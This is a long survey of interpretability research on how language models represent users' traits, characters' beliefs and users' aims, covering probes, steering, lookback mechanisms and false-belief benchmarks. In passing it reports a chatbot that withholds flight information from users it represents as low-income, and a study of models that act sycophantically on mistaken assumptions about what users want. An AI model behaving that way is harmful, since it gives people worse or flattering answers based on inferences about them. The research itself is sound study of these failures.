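None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds, so researchers turn to steering. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg's talk, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. When the chatbot's representation of the user's socioeconomic status was set to middle, it mentioned direct flights from Boston. When the status was set to low, it said there were none. The user's message was the same both times, so its words can't explain the difference.

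Steering shows that the direction can affect the reply, but not whether the model normally relies on it. A steering vector can push activations to values that no ordinary conversation produces, and later layers may respond to these in ways they otherwise never would. The vector may also have effects that its label doesn't describe. One meant to make the model treat the user as poorer might also make words like "budget" and "unfortunately" more likely, without changing what the model represents about the user.

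A probe's accuracy at reading activations is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. The Harvard team's control probes were less accurate than their reading probes but steered better, and the reading directions tended to push activations outside their normal range.

Chen and colleagues' interventions don't show whether a model normally relies on the representation either. A trait can affect the representation, and the representation can affect the reply, even if most of the trait's influence on the reply bypasses the representation. To find out how much passes through it, researchers need to change the user's words while holding the representation at its original value. If the reply then stays the same, the model was relying on that representation.

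*What gives you away* tried something close to this. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and the probe gave an 88% probability that the user was male. Adding an emoji changed the reading to 90% female, and the reply included more about anxiety and more reassurance. Steering the reading back towards male while keeping the emoji removed the extra reassurance. This is only one example, though, and the steering overshot, leaving the probe at 99.8% male rather than 88%, so it didn't restore the representation to its earlier value.

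A failed attempt at steering is not conclusive either. In Kwon's study, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of user did not steer the model at layer 24, where the probe made no errors. Kwon tried one layer after another and found that the probe's weights did steer the model at layer 30. Someone who stopped after the first attempt could easily have concluded that the model ignored what the user wanted.

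## How do models track what a character believes?

People act on what they believe as well as what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot for directions to a restaurant that closed last year believes it is still open. A model that treats this belief as a fact will give useless directions.

Most research on how models represent beliefs uses characters in short stories instead of real users. The researcher who writes a story decides what each character has seen, so there is little doubt about what each character believes.

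The standard test is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children in the 1980s. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but children under four usually choose the box. Sally's belief has to be false because if it were true, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

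Recent language models routinely pass tests like this one, but a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may have seen many versions of the Sally and Anne story in training.

### Early probes for belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes to read both what a story's main character believes and what is actually true. They used BigToM, a collection of short stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers followed each version of the story with a statement about the milk, which gives four combinations:

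| Story | Statement | True in fact? | True according to Noor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | The jug contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | The jug contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, one of the units that make up a layer's attention. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on the best heads predicted what was actually true about 97% of the time. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did better. The researchers report over 80% accuracy for this group, although the best head averaged 78% across 100 random splits of the data.

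The character's belief is harder to predict because it depends on the combination of the type of milk and whether Noor saw the swap. A classifier that adds separate points for each can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The best head's 78% is only slightly higher. But a classifier that reached 75% this way would get every statement right for one version of the story and only half of them for the other. The best head scored 81% when the character's belief was true and 76% when it was false, so it probably carried some information about the combination.

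Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads towards "true according to the character but false in fact" and asked the models what the character believed:

| Model | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions of a story right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

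Random directions made little difference. The last column is the most informative, because a model that always gave the out-of-date answer would score 100% on false beliefs without tracking what anyone had seen. By this measure Mistral improved greatly, while DeepSeek may mostly have replaced one bias with another. The Mistral directions also raised accuracy on false beliefs from 64% to 71% on a second set of stories with a different format.

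### Labels for order

The probes located some of the information about Noor's belief but didn't show how the model computes what she believes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced that computation step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model should answer "coffee". When asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown", because under the prompt's instructions characters only know about what they did or saw. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of such questions correctly, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version answered 35% correctly. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had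 answered correctly.

As the model reads the story, it gives each character, object and drink a label, called an ordering ID, based on its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The labels don't depend on the words themselves, so Carla's label would be the same if her name were Priya.

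The idea came from earlier work on how models track which things belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark related items with vectors that behave like points on a continuous scale. Models easily confuse nearby vectors but can tell distant ones apart.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, then found a direction in activation space that mostly tracks order. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The boxes lined up along this direction in the order the text mentioned them. In one example, pushing Box Z's activation one step along the direction made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, and pushing the activation two steps made the model answer "map".

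Adding filler words before the list moved every box later in the text but barely changed where the boxes fell along this direction. The direction therefore represents a box's order in the list (first, second, third) rather than the number of tokens before it.

### Two lookbacks

The model uses these labels in a procedure that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier word along with the information to be retrieved, the payload. It puts another copy, the pointer, at a later word, where it needs the payload. It then finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the payload. In the same way, a cloakroom attendant attaches a numbered tag to your coat, gives you a matching one, and uses it to find the coat when you return.

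Attention does the matching. It computes a score for how well the pointer at the later word fits the address at each earlier word, and an earlier word's share of the attention is proportional to e^score. Suppose the pointer scores 4 against the address at "coffee" and 1 against the address at "beer". If these were the only two words, the share for "coffee" would be

e^4 / (e^4 + e^1) = 0.95

so nearly all the information that attention brings forward would come from "coffee".

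To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model first finds the drink that goes with them. Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback. While processing the story, the model copies the labels "second character" and "second object" to the word "coffee". These two labels form an address, and the payload stored with them is "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two labels to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". There they act as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".

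The model now has the drink's place in the order but not its name. In the answer lookback, it uses "second drink" as a pointer. The matching address is again at "coffee", but this time the payload is the word itself, which the model retrieves and gives as its answer.

A model processes the story before it reaches the question, so labelling the drinks lets it answer whichever question comes without working out every possible answer in advance.

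### A third answer

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with interchange interventions. They patched activations from a counterfactual prompt into the model's run on an original prompt, then compared the model's answer with the exact answer the account predicted.

In the original prompt, Bob's beer comes first, Carla's coffee comes second, and the right answer is "coffee". The counterfactual prompt has the same question but a story with different drinks. Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea".

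Suppose the researchers copy the activation at the final colon from the counterfactual run into the original run. If it contains the word "tea", the model should now output "tea". If it contains nothing relevant, the model should still output "coffee". But if it contains the pointer for the answer lookback, it contains "first drink", because tea came first in the counterfactual story. The first drink in the original story is beer, so the model should output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts and doesn't appear in the counterfactual story.

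When the team patched layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So between layers 52 and 56, the model replaces the drink's position in the order with its name.

Because the story had only two drinks, a patch that only disrupted the right answer might also have produced "beer". Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, which makes this explanation less likely. Dai and colleagues' experiment with seven boxes also counts against it, because larger pushes along the direction moved the model's answer further down the list.

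Another experiment tested the binding lookback, using a counterfactual story with the same two sentences in the opposite order, so Carla and her coffee came first. The team copied the activation at "beer" in one story to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". Only the words' labels differed between the stories, but at layers 33 to 38 the patch changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

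The account also predicts that swapping the order labels at the characters and objects should not change the answer. The swap changes both the pointer and the address, so they still match, as if you had changed the number on both your coat and your ticket. As predicted, the swap had little effect by itself, but it changed the answer when the team held the activations at the drinks fixed so that the addresses stayed the same.

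Together, the experiments give this sequence for Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| What the activations contain | Where | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Second character" and "second object" | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | 20–34 |
| Both of those labels and "second drink" | "coffee" | 33–38 |
| "Second drink" | The final colon | 34–52 |
| The word "coffee" | The final colon | After 56 |

### When one character watches another

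If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's, the answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The two lookbacks can't produce this answer by themselves, because Bob is the first character, the cup is the second object, and neither drink has that pair of labels.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. At the sentence about who can see whom, the model creates a label for the relation between Bob and Carla. One copy of the label stays at that sentence as the address, and another goes to the question as the pointer. The payload seems to be Carla's label, "second character", which would let the model use what Carla did to answer a question about Bob.

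To test this, the team copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which they can't. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and the answer position changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when the team applied both patches. This fits a lookback at layers 24 to 31, because applying one patch changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match.

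The evidence about the payload is weaker. The patch worked less well when the team blocked the flow of information from earlier sentences to the visibility sentence, which is consistent with the model needing to retrieve Carla's label at that point. But in a story with only two people, it is hard to tell whether the payload means "Carla" or "the other person". Adding a third character would help, but none of the models the team tried could reliably answer visibility questions about three characters.

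### Other models and stories

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same overall pattern on the two-character stories. The team also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, the dataset that includes Noor's story. They copied the activation at the final token from an unrelated story, whose answer was "thrilling plot", into a story whose answer was "almond milk". At layers 33 to 51, the patch changed the answer to "oat milk". The copied activation apparently carried only the information that the answer was the first of the two options.

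Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on BigToM, where changing one detail of a story often makes the rest incoherent. They also found that the same kind of pointer occupied a different subspace, or set of directions, in each dataset. A tool trained to read the pointer in restaurant stories might therefore fail on Noor's story, even if the model follows the same procedure in both.

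*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that models answer false-belief questions by drawing on a more general ability to detect when a representation differs from reality. The procedure may therefore not be specific to minds either.

### Where the belief is

The lookback experiments suggest that a model assembles Carla's belief when a question calls for it, rather than keeping a running record of what she learns. The information that Carla believes the cup contains coffee is at the word "coffee", with labels for the second character and the second object. A statement about the milk could prompt the same kind of retrieval as a question, which may be why Zhu and colleagues could read Noor's belief at the end of such a statement.

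Who a label refers to also depends on the story. "Second character" refers to Carla only because she appears after Bob, so a researcher who found this label in a model's activations would still have to work out whose belief it marked.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reached a similar conclusion for beliefs that the text states outright. They tested several models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the activations that controlled which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. The same part controlled the colour the model gave for reality almost as strongly, so it held a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

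The model chooses between belief and reality when it processes the question. When a prompt ended with "The cup is", the models tended to answer "red", the cup's real colour. Steele and colleagues then took part of an activation from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour, and inserted it at the end of the prompt. The models now always answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than the colour from the other text. The inserted part acted like an instruction to report the belief. Removing the corresponding part from OLMo-2-7B during ordinary processing cut its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, which is good evidence that the model normally relies on it.

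A probe alone would have been misleading here. In one of the Qwen models, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but that information wasn't in the part that controlled the answer.

Steele and colleagues also found that models need less computation for stated beliefs than for inferred ones. If the text says what colour Anna believes something is, the model can use that colour directly, but it needs a lookback to infer a belief from what someone saw. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which of two painters an observer had seen changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what someone could see did not change stated beliefs.

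### Longer texts

Order labels work well for two characters, such as Bob and Carla, but less well for many. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of simple facts, such as who loves which food. In lists of 20 facts, order controlled the answer for facts near the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour for facts in the middle. The order signal there was blurred and often pointed to a neighbouring fact.

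When order alone is not enough, models can also search for the word in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieve what goes with it, or use a pointer that leads straight to the answer word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple simulation of how one model combined both methods with order. The simulation's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a version that used order alone scored 0.44. In a longer story, a model might find Carla's belief partly through her name.

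*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied passages that give more than one fact about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. It found that the models represented this information in a grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Jose's current city would be in the cell for "second person, second relation". Moving an activation to another cell changed the model's answer accordingly.

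Such a grid is closer to a file on each person, because all of Jose's facts share a row. But the row still represents whoever is mentioned second in the passage, and the facts are still stored at separate words. The passages also describe facts about people rather than their beliefs.

None of these experiments tested how a model tracks the beliefs of its own user, who may never appear as a named character. If the model uses lookbacks here too, the user's belief that a restaurant is open might be represented at the words where they mentioned the restaurant, and the model would connect it to the user only when answering a later question. A probe applied only at one fixed place, such as the end of the user's latest message, could then miss the belief even though the model could retrieve it.

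## Is belief tracking about minds, and how easily does it break?

A photograph can go out of date, much like a belief. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, the photograph still shows it on Elm Avenue. Psychologists use outdated photographs to check whether a task that seems to require thinking about minds really does. A region of the human brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs with the same content. The standard interpretation is that people have brain mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds.

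Sahin and colleagues made the same comparison in language models and added variables in Python code, a case that involves neither minds nor ordinary language. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the experiments on Gemma-2-27B.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Each prompt describes a representation and a change in the world, then asks about the representation:

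| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves the truck | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the move | The photographer takes the picture after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | b is a copy of list a, then a changes | b is a second name for list a, then a changes | What is the second item in b? |

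In Python, a copied list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the original gives the new values because both names refer to the same list.

The researchers needed to separate "Alice's belief is out of date" from "the answer is Elm Avenue", so they built pairs of prompts that differ in only one of these respects. Suppose in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away, and in the other it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. The right answer is "Elm Avenue" in both stories, but Alice's belief is out of date only in the first.

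The team then copied the output of a single attention head, at the last token, from the first run into the second. If the head carries the street name, the answer should stay the same. If it carries the information that the belief is out of date, the answer should shift towards "Juniper Lane", the truck's old location in the second story, which is the wrong answer for both stories.

The causal mediation score measures how far the patch moves the model towards the predicted answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and raising one answer's lead over another by 1 logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The formula is

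causal mediation score = lead of the predicted answer with the patch - its lead without the patch

If "Juniper Lane" trails "Elm Avenue" by 5 logits without the patch and by 2 with it, the head's score is (-2) - (-5) = 3.

In Qwen, the heads that carried information about whether the belief was out of date were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that carried the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. On pairs that differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with its actual score, across all 1,920 heads. The model therefore seems to work out whether the belief is out of date in one step and retrieve the answer in another.

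Sahin and colleagues then correlated the heads' scores between tasks:

| Tasks compared | Heads for "out of date" | Heads for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief and Python | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Photograph and Python | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Some overlap between beliefs and photographs could come from the stories, which share streets, trucks and whole phrases. The Python prompts share almost no wording with the stories, so the correlation of 0.90 is stronger evidence that the model uses the same heads for a general purpose.

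The same heads could still do different things in different tasks, so the team also steered them. For each task, they took 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs and found the difference between the average output on out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They scaled these differences to the same size and added them as steering directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. Directions from belief prompts shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions did. Directions from photograph prompts shifted it by 23.2, and directions from Python prompts by 15.6.

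Transfer was weaker in other cases. On photograph prompts, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions, and Python directions had 23%. On Python prompts, belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the effect of Python directions. The tasks share a signal, but each may also have something specific to it.

### What divergence detection computes

Sahin and colleagues call the shared step "divergence detection". Its output seems to indicate whether to use the old version or the current one, rather than giving the answer itself. To test this, they added the difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts to the residual stream just before the last group of answer heads. When Alice had seen the truck move, these heads normally attended more to its current location, but after the edit they attended more to the old one.

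The model's answers changed less than its attention. One edit lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 93% to 64%, and the opposite edit lowered accuracy on false beliefs only from 97% to 94%. The signal is therefore one of several influences on the answer. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal selects the old or the current version, and that a lookback then finds the right word.

In the stories, the old location always comes first, so a head that seems to represent "out of date" might really represent "first". The Python prompts could separate these two possibilities. Patching the heads worked almost as well when the answer was at the same position in both prompts. The heads' activity also depended on whether the list was a separate copy, even when the item in question had not changed. This suggests they represent something closer to "this is a separate record" than "this item is wrong".

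The researchers don't rule out processing that is specific to beliefs. They tested only three simple storylines, and finding shared heads doesn't prove that there are no specialised ones. They also didn't test desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Patching at the last token is another reason for caution, because the model may already have computed what each character knows by then. In one story, Alice dyes her hair and phones Jennifer to tell her. The call can change Jennifer's belief but can't change a photograph, so the model needs to have learned something about how people acquire beliefs. Patching at the last token can't show where the model uses what it has learned.

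### Two readings

One reading of these results is that language models have no dedicated representation of minds, and that they represent Alice only as something that can hold outdated information, like a photograph or a copied list.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also supports this reading. Steele, Wen and Han used texts that give an object one colour in reality and another in someone's belief, a painting, the past or a hypothetical. They found a small part of the activations that controlled which colour a model gave for one of these contexts, then used it unchanged on the others. They scored the transfer from 0, if the part worked no better than a random one of the same size, to 1, if it worked as well as in its original context. Three small models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts. However, the texts stated every belief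 outright, so the models did not have to infer any.

The other reading is that models do represent minds, using general parts that they also use for other things. For example, a signal for "out of date" could combine with a label for Alice and the name of a street to represent where Alice believes the truck is. Reusing parts this way would be efficient, because text is full of other things that differ from the present, such as old maps, quotations and memories. Any competent system might handle beliefs this way.

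I find the second reading more plausible for these experiments, because what a representation is about depends on the whole combination and how the model uses it. But people act on their beliefs, and a photograph does not act on what it shows, so a model that represents someone's belief should also use it to predict what they will do. Older models often failed to do this. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-70B on stories such as the one about Noor and the swapped milk. When a character's belief was false, the model identified the belief 87% of the time but predicted the character's action only 52% of the time.

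### Small changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues' main experiment was about how robust these representations are. Like Zhu and colleagues, they trained probes for what was actually true in a story and for what the character believed, this time on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. They then changed the prompts in four ways:

- adding ten random tokens before the statement about the milk
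- adding a second statement, taken from an unrelated story
- specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story
- stating what the character believed at the start

In the Llama models, the first three changes generally made the probes for the character's belief less accurate, even though specifying the time should have made the task clearer. Stating the initial belief helped. Probes for what was actually true stayed close to 100% accurate, except that the unrelated statement lowered their accuracy to about 95%.

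This contrast may arise partly because the two tasks differ in difficulty, since only the probe for Noor's belief has to take into account what she saw. Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95% on what was actually true. The result therefore doesn't prove that models generally represent reality more robustly than beliefs.

Larger models had more accurate representations of the character's belief. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B but about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Chat training raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

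Steering could correct many wrong answers. Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations as it responded. Llama-2-13B-chat then got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right for 91% of stories, up from 47%. Steering individual attention heads, as Zhu and colleagues had done, raised this share only to 59%.

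Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a different kind of fragility when they tested versions of Olmo2 and Pythia from different stages of training. The models began to succeed on false-belief tasks late in pre-training, and only if they were large enough. Post-training improved their performance. But a verb such as "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character whose belief was true.

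In these stories, one character always knows where the object is, yet Olmo2-13B's answers about that character depended on what the other character knew. A similar error could lead a chatbot to confuse what the user knows with what the user's landlord knows.

### Stories designed to fool a model

The most widely cited evidence of fragility comes from stories designed to make models fail. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds a story a few events at a time. Characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell each other things, and sometimes one of them secretly watches or gets distracted. The program tracks what each character knows, so it can generate questions with reliable answers. It tests a model on partial stories and favours those the model gets wrong, while steering towards a requested number of characters and events.

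Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These are each model's worst results across 18 types of story, and the program had selected the stories to be difficult for that model. On a random sample of questions about the selected stories, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%.

Many of the errors had little to do with differences between minds. Some questions had the same answer for every character, so a model only had to track the events. GPT-4o answered 37% of these correctly, compared with 58% of the questions whose answer depended on the character. Llama's scores were 31% and 49%. If models track beliefs with general mechanisms, as Sahin and colleagues' results suggest, we should expect belief tracking to fail when those mechanisms don't track the events correctly.

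Training on the generated stories raised a small Llama model's score from 68% to 95% on an older false-belief test, but its score stayed below 1% on a test made of long conversations. Sclar and colleagues suspect that length was the problem, since they had trained the model only on short texts.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Because the program searches for each model's own weaknesses, a fair comparison would need new stories for each new model.

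Results on other tests are mixed. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points above human participants on false-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched them, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18 points below them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points below. All four models came out in 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

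Researchers disagree about how much reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved on earlier models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new versions of the altered tasks that earlier models had failed, and found that reasoning models handled changes to the wording and the task better. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new way of reasoning about minds.

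*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than similar models without reasoning. Making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. But on one test, DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so part of its difficulty came from the question format.

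### What the tests measure

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that passing a false-belief test doesn't settle whether a model has a theory of mind. Their example is the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether animals recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

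Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two different questions. The first is whether models give the same answers as people, and most of the positive evidence concerns this. The second is whether models reach those answers by the same kind of computation, which sceptics usually have in mind when they design altered tests. Hu and colleagues think the second question is more useful. Sahin and colleagues' results count against a close match between models' computation and people's, provided that people do have dedicated machinery for reasoning about minds.

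A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Developers may also train new models on published examples that earlier models failed, which raises scores without necessarily changing how the models solve them.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In one well-known test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Several models correctly predicted that Sam would believe the label, but they made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. They may have failed to consider Sam's point of view, or to work out that a transparent bag shows its contents. People also do worse on altered stories like this one, although not as badly as the models did.

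The wording of a written test can mislead too. In a puppet show, nobody needs to mention that Sam can't smell the popcorn. A story that includes this detail implies that it matters, which may lead a reader to expect Sam to rely on the label. The effect of "thinks" that Rivière and Jones found may have a similar cause, since people often say "she thinks" instead of "she knows" when they doubt the belief.

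Hu and colleagues recommend simpler tests, with controls for skills such as physical reasoning and remembering a long story. They make an exception for products that could harm their users, where it may be right to require a model to succeed however complicated the situation is. Bad advice from a chatbot does as much damage when the chatbot has lost track of events as when it can't represent the user's beliefs at all.

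## Do models represent what the user is after?

Someone who shows a chatbot a poem they have written may want praise or advice on improving it. Knowing what the user believes isn't enough to decide which to give.

Two 2026 studies looked for this kind of aim inside language models. Kwon found that models represent what a user wants from a reply but sometimes fail to act on it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found that models act on what they assume users want, and argued that these assumptions are often wrong.

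### Recognition or evaluation

Kwon wrote 120 paired messages in which a user shares something they have made. In each pair, one user wants recognition and the other wants an evaluation. The messages open differently but end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In that pair, one user is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share their work, while the other asks the model to be blunt about its flaws. The probe read the activation at the last position before the model's reply.

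Each aim had eight phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for every pair. The word classifier had scored 48% on this test, but the probe scored 100% at its best layer, both in Qwen2.5-3B, the study's main model, and in five others with up to 14 billion parameters.

Users who wanted an evaluation asked for one, while those who wanted recognition made no request, so the probe might have detected only whether a message contained a request. Kwon rewrote the recognition messages to include requests too, such as asking the model to celebrate and not give any notes. Probes on four models still scored 89% to 100%, depending on the layer, compared with 69% for the word classifier.

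Probes also scored 99% on versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had not gone through post-training. Models therefore seem to learn this distinction from predicting text, as expected from Andreas's argument.

### Aims that users only imply

People often leave their aim unstated. In a second set of messages, the birdhouse is either a birthday present for the user's mother or a piece for the user's portfolio. Kwon took the present to imply a wish for appreciation and the portfolio piece to imply a wish for scrutiny. Probes on the six models identified the implied aim 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word classifier.

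A present for someone's mother is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe could have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each aim, trained a probe on only the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Because all the training messages were warm, the probe could not learn to tell the aims apart by warmth alone. It scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models therefore represent something about the aim besides warmth, but a probe trained on one emotional tone can lose much of its accuracy on another.

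In a third set of messages, the user described a difficulty and implied that they wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes scored 71% to 86% at telling the two apart, compared with 57% for a baseline that used only the words of the message. This distinction was harder to detect than whether the user wanted recognition or evaluation.

### When the reply doesn't fit the aim

Kwon then checked whether the models' replies respected the users' wishes. A reply to someone who wanted recognition passed if it didn't offer feedback. Qwen2.5-3B's replies passed 65% of the time. The others failed politely, for example by saying the model would love to read the user's short story and provide feedback. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at a later layer raised the pass rate to 98%.

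| Model | Wish for recognition honoured by default | Honoured when steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models showed a clear gap. Probes decoded the stated aim perfectly in all six, so the probe scores don't predict which models will follow it.

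Even in the first three models, the user's aim had some effect on the replies. The two Qwen models offered feedback in 77% and 80% of their replies to users who asked for it. They offered it less often to users who wanted recognition, but still in 35% and 40% of replies.

An explicit instruction worked nearly as well as steering. When a system prompt told Qwen2.5-3B what the user wanted, the model complied 93% of the time. A vaguer prompt to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted this prompt as permission to help.

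The 98% also comes from short replies of about 40 tokens. In a smaller test with 24 messages, the steered model offered feedback in three replies when they were kept short and in 17 when it could write 100 tokens. In the longer replies, it acknowledged the user's work first and then reverted to offering feedback.

Steering could also override what a user had explicitly asked for. When Kwon applied the same vector to messages requesting an evaluation, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The vector may make the model represent every user as wanting recognition, or it may just suppress feedback.

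Kwon argues against the second explanation because a separate direction, fitted to whether the replies contained feedback, had a low cosine similarity with the steering vector (0.09 to 0.13). But two very different directions can have the same effect on a reply, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. For the choice between sympathy and a solution, the steering vector failed a basic check, because random vectors of the same size changed the replies about as much as it did.

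### How often do models act on what they represent?

In some tasks, a model's representation of an aim controls what it does. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of steps to program, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They copied the output of 122 attention heads just before the model started a step in Python and inserted it into a run where the model was writing C++. The model then carried out at least part of the same step in C++ about 87% of the time on average. The aim was the model's own next step, and the prompt had spelled it out. A model has to infer much more about a user's aim when, for example, the user mentions a present for their mother.

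Models are less consistent about acting on what a user has left unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, all now several generations old, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models said yes for 60% to 80% of them. But when just given the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was a bias towards that answer.

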